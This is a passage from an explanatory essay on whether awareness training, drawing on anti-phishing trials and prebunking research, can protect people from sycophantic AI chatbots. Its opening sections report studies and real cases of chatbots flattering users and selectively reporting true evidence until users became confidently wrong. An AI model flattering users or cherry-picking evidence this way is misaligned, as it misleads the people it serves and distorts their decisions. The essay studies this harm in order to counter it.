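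Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened to half the unsuspecting users when every reply was sycophantic, and the rate rose significantly even when only 10% of replies were.

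They then made the user aware of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not of how often it does so, which she estimated as she went along. If the replies kept matching what she had just said, she concluded that the chatbot was flattering her and gave its evidence less weight. This greatly reduced spiralling. PPC Land notes that the graph's scale reaches only 1.5% for aware users, against 60% for unsuspecting ones. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, aware users still spiralled significantly more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant flattery is easy to detect.

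The researchers also tested a chatbot that could choose which evidence to report but couldn't invent any. Aware users spiralled more often with this chatbot than with the one that made things up, probably because selective reporting leaves fewer statistical traces. Fact-checking wouldn't reveal the selection either, because each claim would be true.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but that limit applies only to people who have no other source of information. The simulated user never asks a doctor, reads a leaflet or ends the conversation, and she has only one yes-or-no question to settle. She also knows exactly how reliable each piece of evidence is, an advantage real people lack. The model supports the claim that selected evidence can mislead someone who knows it may be selected. It can't support the claim that warmth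 can persuade people despite their awareness, because the simulated user has no feelings.

Chandra and colleagues also point to the real cases of Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men at some point suspected their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling. However, their stories became known because things went badly, and users who grew suspicious and stopped don't make the news.

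### Right on average

The best reply to the formal argument is that a rational person's beliefs stay right on average, whatever a persuader does. In the courtroom example, the judge ends up thinking guilt is 50% likely in 60 of 100 cases and 0% likely in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this holds for any investigation the prosecutor could design, so the prosecutor can change the judge's belief in individual cases but can't make her overestimate guilt overall.

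The same logic limits how badly an aware user can do in the chatbot model. Someone whose 99% confidence is justified will still be wrong one time in a hundred. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that a rational user who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The small rates for aware users are about what the 99% threshold permits, so they don't show that awareness failed. They do show that runs of bad luck can still mislead aware users, and that some levels of sycophancy make such runs more common.

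The paper largely supports this. Aware users' estimates of sycophancy tracked the truth on average. They moved towards the right answer when the chatbot was mostly impartial, and stayed near 50% when it mostly flattered them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns may reduce spiralling but probably won't eliminate it, and add that even a tiny rate among a billion users would affect many people. This is a good reason to do more than raise awareness, but it doesn't show that awareness is ineffective.

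An average can also hide changes in individuals' beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a user who doesn't know that the chatbot picks examples to fit their theory. Across many such users, the average belief stays the same, but each user becomes surer of their initial guess. In an accompanying experiment, 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers from examples an AI gave them. Only 5.9% succeeded with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, compared with 29.5% when the examples came from a random list. Nobody warned the participants about the bias, so the experiment shows how much it can hinder people who don't suspect it, but not how much a warning would have helped.

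Real people may already make some allowance for flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 types, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive them apart. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it still didn't push them further apart than no chat did.

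Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect some flattery and discount it, so flattery distorts choices only when it exceeds what users expect or when the users are naive. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, using AI already gives people some of the awareness that a course would try to teach. But the experiment didn't train anyone, and splitting a sum of money gives people little reason to want comfort. The result is strong evidence that people don't simply absorb a chatbot's bias, but weaker evidence about people who want reassurance about a personal decision, such as leaving their husband.

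### Influence should outlast trust

If the doubters are right, warnings should lower people's trust in a flattering AI without lowering its influence on them. Warned users should rate the AI as less objective but feel just as understood by it and end up just as convinced that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues designed their experiment with warning labels to look for this gap between trust and influence. Researchers who measured only people's opinions of the AI would miss the gap and conclude that the warning had worked.

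If people forget their reasons for discounting a compliment sooner than they forget the compliment, a warning should also look most effective right after the conversation and less effective a few days later, when they decide whether to apologise or resign. Phishing-trained employees should do no better than untrained colleagues with a flattering assistant, even if they are quicker to call it biased.

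Users would then need protection that doesn't depend on what they know, such as a less sycophantic model or a friend who hears the other side of the quarrel.

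## How well anti-phishing training works against phishing

Both sides of the argument assume that phishing-trained employees learned something from their training. If the training barely reduces clicks on phishing emails, there would be little benefit to carry over to a chatbot.

Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the efficacy of simulated phishing a "hotly-debated topic". Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compared trained staff with untrained staff who received the same emails, and others did not. These studies can show only how much the training protects people against phishing, not whether that protection extends to emotionally persuasive AI.

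### The hospital trial

The trial by Ho and colleagues at UC San Diego Health is the most informative of these comparisons. It covered 19,789 employees over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees either to get one of the four lesson pages after clicking or to a control group that saw only an error page.

The trial used ten emails, and some were far more convincing than others. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see far fewer people click, and might well credit its training. Comparing trained employees with a control group that gets the same emails helps prevent this mistake.

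Trained employees' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Adjusted for the email, the month and earlier failures, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The effect is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the differences between emails. On the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% in the four trained groups.

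Everyone had to take the annual online course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead checked whether employees who had taken it recently did better, and found no significant link. Those who had finished within the past month failed about as often as those who had finished more than a year earlier. This test is weaker than a comparison with untrained employees, because a course whose benefits never faded would give the same result. But such benefits usually do fade. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reviewed more than a dozen studies, including one in which people were still better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones four months after training, but not after six.

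Employees closed the embedded lessons in under ten seconds in more than half of all sessions, and completed them in only 24%.

Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues who had received interactive lessons without completing one. The lesson may have taught them something, or people who finish security lessons may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because completing a plain-text lesson brought no such benefit, and careful people should have done better there too.

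That argument is reasonable, but the interactive lesson took more effort to complete. It required people to answer every question, whereas the text version only required scrolling down and pressing a button, so the people who completed the interactive lesson may have been more careful to begin with. Even if the whole 19% reduction came from learning, it would only lower a 10% risk to a little over 8%.

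### A lesson or a reminder?

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which lessons made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company received eight simulated phishing emails. Half were shown a voluntary lesson page if they fell for an email, and the other half were not. The lesson group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other group, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

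Lain and colleagues suspect that the lesson page gave people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said it had made them feel that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page meant that the IT department had stopped a real attack. However, only 151 people completed the questionnaire. The hospital trial found a small benefit instead of harm, so lessons don't seem to backfire everywhere.

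The same experiment tested a short warning above the simulated emails. Employees who saw it clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group without it. This difference is much larger than any effect of the lessons. However, real emails never carried these warnings, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

A second experiment tried to find out which part of embedded training makes people less likely to fall for phishing. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who fell for one saw a lesson page. Others saw no lesson but got an email from the IT department the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Members of the control group never found out that they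 had failed.

| What followed a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email from IT | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The lesson and the email each reduced repeat failures compared with no intervention, with no significant difference between them. The researchers conclude that embedded training works by reminding people about phishing, and that the lesson's content adds little. Their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost none had read the lesson page, and the few who had read it said they already knew the rules. They blamed their mistakes on the number of emails they had to get through.

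The numbers behind this conclusion are small. In the last column, 7.9% is ten people, and the other percentages are one or two people each. The email from IT was also more than a reminder, because it contained a threat and notified the employee's boss. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder on its own. They did show that the lesson had no detectable advantage over an email that taught nothing.

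A short-lived reminder effect could also explain why the two experiments had different results. The later one tested people again within weeks, when they may still have been alert, while the earlier one spread its emails over more than a year. If training helps only by keeping people thinking about phishing for a few weeks, there is little reason to expect it to help someone talking to a chatbot.

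### Did compulsory lessons halve the risk?

The best result for training comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. Over 12 months, they sent more than 13,000 simulated emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short lesson before resuming normal work. Employees fell for 8.5% of the emails in January, before the lessons began, and 4.2% in the last quarter.

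Tóth and colleagues credit the training, and stress that their lessons were compulsory while those in the 15-month experiment were voluntary. But all 20 companies trained their staff, so the researchers can only compare earlier months with later ones, which also differed in other ways.

The emails came from 31 templates, with success rates from 0% to 36%. Three had Halloween, Black Friday or end-of-year themes, so they presumably went out in the last quarter. Their success rates were 5.5%, 1.6% and 2.3%. Staff may have become good at spotting phishing by then, or a Black Friday offer may just be a weak lure in an office inbox. Finding out would have required sending the same emails to untrained staff.

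The results also depended on timing. The rate was lowest in August, at 2.8%, when most employees were on leave. During hiring periods, new recruits were less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. In the training's favour, Tóth and colleagues found that emails lost effectiveness at a similar rate whichever emotional appeal they used, which a few weak templates wouldn't easily explain.

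They also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, and treat this as evidence that immediate feedback works. But most people who fell for one email would never fall for another even if they learned nothing. Suppose everyone receives ten emails and has a 5.1% chance of falling for each, the study's average rate. About 41% of people would then fall at least once and 32% exactly once, so 78% of those who fell would do so only once. The reported 70% is slightly worse, but it doesn't show that feedback failed either, because some people are easier to fool than others and a fairer benchmark would therefore be lower than 78%.

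Studies with a comparison group give little reason to think that making training mandatory would make it effective. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group had to watch lectures and pass a quiz, another also had to do interactive exercises, and a control group got no training until the study was over. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email. Neither form of training significantly changed how many people clicked (p = 0.45) or reported the email (p = 0.42). The email's difficulty made a clear difference, with 7% of people clicking when it was easy to spot and 15% when it was hard.

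In a smaller sample of about 4,000 employees, the same researchers had found that those who did interactive exercises reported phishing 37% more often than untrained colleagues (Rozema and Davis, 2025, *Does Phishing Training Work?*). They found no significant effect on reporting in the larger study.

Rozema and Davis had only a small control group because the firm had to train most staff for legal reasons. Their training also came before the test, while Tóth and colleagues gave a compulsory lesson right after a mistake. The evidence on compulsory lessons for people who have already failed is more limited, but it also suggests little benefit. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2019 study of more than 5,400 healthcare employees. Those who had clicked on at least five of 15 simulated emails had to take a course, but their click rates barely changed afterward. In the six-week experiment, compulsory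 training after a second failure made no significant difference, but only about 20 people in the main comparison had to take it, so even a sizeable benefit could have gone undetected.

The lack of an untrained control group therefore probably explains much of the gap between Tóth and colleagues' result and the others, but perhaps not all of it. Their programme was unusually intensive, with frequent tests, compulsory lessons, an annual course and two company-wide sessions, and that combination could have had a real benefit.

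### Knowing more and clicking anyway

Training does teach people things. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training, a category broader than phishing. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations:

| Outcome | *d* | 95% confidence interval | Untrained people whom the average trained person outscores |
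|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 64% |

(The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.)

Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour. Their interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes both no effect and a large one. The hospital trial is more precise. Its 9.5% reduction in odds converts, by a standard method, to a *d* of about 0.06, which is near the bottom of Prümmer and colleagues' interval.

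Part of the gap between knowledge and behaviour comes from how researchers measure them. A quiz that asks whether an email is phishing makes people suspicious in a way that an ordinary inbox doesn't. Laboratory volunteers also pay more attention to training than employees do. Ho and colleagues mention one laboratory study in which people spent 15 minutes on training, whereas the typical hospital employee spent ten seconds or less.

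The weak effect on clicks might understate how much training helps people with a chatbot. If employees know the warning signs but miss them because they are rushing through their email, they might use that knowledge better in an unhurried conversation. But the interviewees who knew the rules and clicked anyway had failed to think of phishing at the right moment, and a friendly assistant gives people even less reason to think of manipulation than a suspicious email does.

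### What repetition does to a small benefit

The benefit of 1.7 percentage points is for a single message, and attackers can send many. If a person has the same chance *p* of falling for each message, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of falling for at least one of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Take a risk of 10% per message without training and 8.3% with it, which is roughly the difference in the hospital trial:

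| Messages received | Caught at least once, 10% risk | Caught at least once, 8.3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 34% | 29% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 12 | 72% | 65% |
| 24 | 92% | 88% |

After a year of monthly phishing messages, 72% of untrained staff have fallen for at least one, compared with about 65% of trained staff. Trained staff reach 72% two or three months later, after 14 or 15 messages.

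Assuming independence is unrealistic, mainly because some people are more easily fooled than others. Suppose half the staff have a 2% chance of falling for each message and the other half have an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but only 56% of staff would fall for at least one of 12 messages, because many of the failures would be repeats by the same people. Failing a test can also put someone on their guard for a while, and colleagues warn each other.

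As expected, fewer employees fail in practice than the formula predicts, because it assumes that each result is independent. In the hospital trial, the share of employees who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, compared with a predicted 64% or so. Hundreds of these employees avoided seven simulated emails and then clicked on the eighth. In the 15-month experiment, 32% of employees clicked at least once, compared with a prediction of about 37%. The formula therefore overestimates failures, but the actual rates are still too high for the training to count as effective protection.

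The formula also leaves out a protection that phishing targets have and chatbot users mostly lack. When many employees receive the same email, one person's report can protect the others. In the 15-month experiment, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, fast enough to help stop a real mass attack. A private conversation with a flattering assistant has no other recipients who could report it.

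### From one phishing email to the next

If people can't apply what they learn from one phishing email to another, they are unlikely to apply it to a chatbot. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues studied this transfer between emails, known as near transfer, in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). They used 192,840 records from a large research university, each of one employee receiving one simulated phishing email. The records cover 19,341 employees and 17 emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page.

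Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Part of that gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking than others. The rest could be an effect of the click and the lesson that followed. To separate the two, Hydari and colleagues weighted the data so that earlier behaviour no longer predicted who clicked, and adjusted for lasting differences between individuals. In their main estimate, clicking on one email and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by 7.1 percentage points. When they adjusted only for individual differences, they got 1.4 points, and they think the true effect probably lies between the two.

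They then measured how similar consecutive emails were. They coded each email for five cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the organisation's internal affairs. Similarity was the number of cues that two emails shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, if one email used authority and urgency and the next used authority and curiosity, their similarity was one out of three, or 0.33. A click on the first email raised the chance of a click on the second by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no cues, and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical.

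Employees who had just read a lesson about an urgent email did especially badly on the next urgent email, when successful teaching should have made them do especially well. People who had clicked were also more likely to click again on dissimilar emails, so the smaller effect there isn't a sign of broad learning.

The lessons may not have caused the repeat clicks. Every clicker saw a lesson, so there was no group of clickers without one for comparison. Some people may always be vulnerable to urgency and others to curiosity. They would repeat their mistakes mostly on similar emails even if the lessons had no effect, and adjusting for each person's overall tendency to click wouldn't remove that pattern.

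The design of the lesson seemed to matter a great deal. When the lesson page had none of the features that Hydari and colleagues coded, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was only 1.3 points when the page addressed the emotion or mental shortcut behind the mistake, and 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Repeat clicking was slightly more common after pages that marked the warning signs in the email. Ho and colleagues, who assigned lessons at random, also found no clear advantage for pages built around the email that had fooled the employee.

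The lesson about emotions is the most relevant to a flattering assistant, but the university didn't assign lesson designs at random. It used this lesson only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and those emails tended to be followed by less repeat clicking anyway. The lower rate of repeat clicking after this lesson may therefore be due to the emails rather than the lesson.

Evidence about which cues make people click is also inconsistent. In the 20 companies, urgency and authority, two staples of phishing courses, had no meaningful link with an email's success. Appeals to helpfulness had the strongest link, but it was weak (a correlation of 0.07). *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and its preliminary survey results suggest no difference in clicking between types of cue. If appeals to helpfulness do work better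 than urgency and authority, courses that focus on those two neglect the tactic most similar to an AI's warmth.

Researchers could check whether the university's result is real by randomly assigning people to lessons about emotions, lessons about warning signs or no lesson, then testing them on unfamiliar emails. They could also test far transfer by having the same people talk with a persuasive chatbot.

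## Whether prebunking improves judgement or only raises suspicion

Phishing lessons deal with one kind of message, so their weak results don't show whether broader teaching would work better. Prebunking is usually broader, because it teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques that can be used on any subject. It also reaches far more people than any course could. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people. Researchers disagree about whether prebunking makes people better judges of what they read or just more suspicious of everything.

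### Games, videos and texts

The best-known prebunk is *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to win followers without losing credibility, using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The fake stories are deliberately silly, which makes them the weakened dose that inoculation theory requires. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19.

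In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) developed five short prebunking videos on emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy content. The team also ran videos as YouTube advertisements and quizzed users within a day, finding that viewers recognised the technique about 5 to 10% more often than other users.

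Text prebunks often deal with a single claim. One warns readers about a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree about the cause of global warming, and explains what is wrong with it.

### Catching more by flagging more

As in the earlier example of sorting emails, people can catch more false news just by flagging more of everything. For example, someone might flag 80% of false news items and 20% of true ones before training, then 90% of false items and 34% of true ones afterwards.

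Signal detection theory separates ability from suspicion. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. The theory assumes that every item strikes the reader as more or less dubious, that false items seem more dubious on average, and that the reader flags whatever exceeds some cutoff. Ability is the distance between the average false item and the average true one, measured in standard deviations and written *d′*. It follows from the two flagging rates:

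*d′* = *z*(share of false items flagged) − *z*(share of true items flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1.

| | False items flagged | True items flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| **After training** | 90% | 34% | 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 |
| **If ability had improved** | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 |

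The trainee's *d′* is about 1.7 both times, so they are no better at telling the two kinds of item apart. They have lowered their cutoff, which researchers call a change in response bias.

A lower cutoff for judging an item false can still be worthwhile if falsehoods are common or very harmful, but it is a poor tradeoff when most of what people read is sound. In a feed of 100 items with ten false ones, the training above would lead a reader to catch one more falsehood and reject about 13 more true items.

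People also seem to doubt too much already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 303 results from 67 papers. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, usually by a wide margin, but in 203 they made more mistakes about true news than about false news.

### Thirty-three experiments and their critics

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection to five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They measured discrimination as, in effect, the chance that a player rates a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their bias measure runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a stronger tendency to call things false. These are four of the groups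 that played *Bad News*:

| Players | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that when the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false.

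The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half goes a little too far. Across the whole reanalysis, discrimination rose in seven of the eight groups that played a game, by 0.02 on average, and hardly changed in the five comparison groups. Groups of 50 to 100 people are too small to detect a change of that size. The figures are consistent with a slight gain in ability and a larger gain in suspicion. Part of the gain in ability may come from familiarity, because in the study with 13,564 players, the researchers wrote the false items to illustrate techniques from the game.

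*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that prebunking games and videos both helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical of news in general.

With that many participants, chance can't plausibly explain the improvement. Stafford still worries because all the data came from the proponents' own research group. If the group's false items were easier to spot than real misinformation, every experiment would share the flaw, and pooling 33 of them wouldn't remove it. Stafford also points to an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, which collected new data and found that participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

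Other results suggest a small benefit that depends on the lesson. A meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled eight comparisons and found that inoculation increased people's stated preference for sharing real information over misinformation by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.24). In an experiment with 1,583 people, Biddlestone found that videos about polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts all helped viewers detect manipulative content, but only the polarisation video significantly improved their ability to tell it from ordinary content.

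Prebunking probably improves judgement slightly when the test items resemble the lesson. But many of these tests measure whether people can tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, which is different from telling true posts from false ones, because a manipulative post can be true.

### Spotting the emotion but not the falsehood

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested whether recognising emotional manipulation helps people judge what is true. Earlier researchers had mostly used invented posts that made no checkable claim. This team ran five studies, with 7,286 online participants, using headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The design can be illustrated with made-up headlines:

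| | Plain wording | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|
| **True story** | Council shuts bridge after finding cracks | Terror on the death-trap bridge they hid from you |
| **False story** | Council to ban bicycles from town centre | Fury as heartless council rips bicycles from children |

Participants who had watched a prebunking video about emotional language were better at identifying headlines that used it, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

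Noticing emotion helps people spot false headlines only to the extent that false headlines are emotional more often than true ones. If half of the true headlines and half of the false ones are emotional, someone who rejects every emotional headline rejects half of each, and their *d′* (a measure of how well they tell true from false) is zero. If 70% of the false headlines and 30% of the true ones are emotional, the same rule gives a *d′* of about 1.

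Defenders of prebunking can reply that emotional language and misinformation often do go together. Van der Linden and colleagues cite several studies in which misinformation contained more negative emotion than other content, so a lesson about emotional language could be more useful in a real feed than among headlines that researchers have deliberately balanced. They also argue that emotional manipulation is worth recognising for its own sake, since someone could present the same facts without it.

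The reply is reasonable for news but less convincing for an assistant, because a kind tone comes with good advice as well as bad. Someone who learned to notice warmth would still need another way to decide whether the assistant was right about their sister.

Pennycook and colleagues found that the video improved truth discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt, a short intervention that gets people thinking about whether content is accurate. The prompt alone did not improve discernment. The improvement came from greater belief in the true headlines, so the combination reduced unwarranted suspicion.

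In the Cornell podcast *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains that people care about truth, but when they share something, they are often thinking instead about whether it is important or will make them look good. A lesson about emotional language gives them another thing to consider besides truth. The prompt may work by reminding them why the emotion mattered.

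If the same holds for chatbots, teaching people to spot flattery would do little unless they also check whether the answer is correct. The five studies can't confirm this because none of their participants talked to an AI. They are the closest prebunking evidence on emotion, but they tested language meant to alarm readers, with words like "horrifying" and "terrifying", whereas a warm assistant's language is reassuring.

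### Using the lesson without being asked

A quiz about manipulation reminds people to look for it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed that reminder in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Their participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed and behaved as they normally would. Partway through, some watched an unskippable 90-second video about emotional language, and others watched an unrelated video.

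Four experiments with 3,832 people differed in what the feed contained:

- With real tweets (two experiments), the video had no effect on how often people liked or shared emotional posts.
- With invented posts that used five manipulation techniques, including emotional language, it had no effect on sharing.
- With only the invented posts about emotional language, some manipulative and some neutral, it reduced sharing of the manipulative ones by 0.16 standard deviations.

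The real tweets are a slightly unfair test, because a tweet can be emotional without being manipulative, and sharing a moving story isn't a mistake. The second result is more damaging to the case for prebunking. Experts had written those posts as clear examples of manipulation, and people had learned to recognise them in earlier quizzes, but adding other kinds of manipulation to the feed removed the benefit.

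Wang and colleagues attribute this to transfer, which requires people to remember the lesson and realise, unprompted, that it applies. A simulated feed is still an easier test than real life, because participants had seen the video minutes earlier and knew they were in a study.

Not every study using a simulated feed has found this result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK real misinformation posts and found that inoculation reduced engagement with them more than "false" tags did. They measured engagement with misinformation rather than with emotional posts in general, which may explain some of the difference. But lower engagement could also come from caution about everything, so the study doesn't show whether people were judging better.

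### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

Van der Linden and colleagues tested prebunking on Instagram by showing UK users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video advertisement. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using a fake headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, users could answer a one-question quiz about another made-up headline.

Of those who had seen the video, 59.6% correctly identified the emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, though the users tested were probably different members of the same two groups. The gap stayed at about 22 percentage points, even though the video was shorter than most phishing lessons.

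The quiz result is probably too good to take at face value. The quiz offered two options, so guessing would give 50%. The control group did worse than that, which suggests that something about the question misled people. The quiz also had no neutral headline, so a user who had started to see emotional manipulation everywhere would have passed.

The treated and control groups may not have been alike. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full randomisation, and only people who had watched at least half of the video counted as treated. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to target 188,137 control users but only 45,285 treated users. People who watch an advertisement about manipulation and then answer a question about it are presumably more interested in the subject than most. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that identifying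 a manipulation technique is only a first step towards resisting it.

### How long the effect lasts

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. Some participants also got a booster, a second dose after eight or nine days. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

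| Prebunk | Outcome | At once | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | Ratings of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

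(The video's booster figure is for the most effective of three boosters.)

The effect sizes aren't comparable because the outcomes differ. Readers of the text learned one fact and were then tested on whether they still believed it after reading the misleading petition. The *Bad News* figure counts only misleading posts, so it could reflect suspicion as easily as skill. The video had the fairest test, because the researchers wrote a manipulative and a neutral version of each news story and showed each participant one or the other. It also had the smallest immediate effect. A month later, the effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which means the average viewer did better than about 59% of people who never saw the video.

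Even that may be generous, because Maertens and colleagues also say that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks unless people got a booster. They say this when discussing all five experiments, and it doesn't fit the 29-day figure. In the text and game experiments, nearly half of those due for testing after a month had dropped out, and the people who stayed may be the ones who remembered the intervention best.

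The booster results suggest that the effect fades as people forget the lesson. People who watched a booster video that repeated how to spot emotional language later scored 0.44. Those whose video warned about the threat of misinformation without repeating the method scored 0.26, about the same as people who got no booster. Across the experiments, people's memory of the lesson predicted the effect better than how motivated they felt to resist misinformation.

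In the six-week phishing experiment, by contrast, an email with no lesson worked about as well as a lesson, probably because employees already knew the rules. People who have just learned what emotional manipulation looks like may need to be reminded of what they learned. Employees taking a course about persuasive AI would probably be in this second group, at least at first, because few of them already know rules for recognizing flattery.

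### Practising in conversation

If persuasive AI works through conversation, practising in conversation might prepare people better than a video. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a system called MindFort to try this. Sixty-five people took four short lessons, each about a true health claim. Depending on the lesson, they read about the topic, researched and wrote a refutation, debated with a chatbot named Forty, or did nothing. They then read a persuasive five-paragraph attack on the claim that misused citations. Afterwards, they rated how certain they still were of the claim on the 15-point scale McGuire used in 1961.

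After adjustment for people's initial susceptibility, the debate protected them better than reading or writing did. Szabó and colleagues call the advantage "nuanced", and the study was small. The attack also came immediately afterwards, so the study did not measure how long the protection lasts.

A much larger experiment found little advantage in talking to a chatbot over reading an article. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruited 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Participants either talked to a chatbot or read an AI-written article. Each format had one version that refuted a type of election rumour in advance and another that covered an unrelated topic. Everyone then read two real articles containing such rumours, for instance that thousands of non-citizens had voted in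 Nevada.

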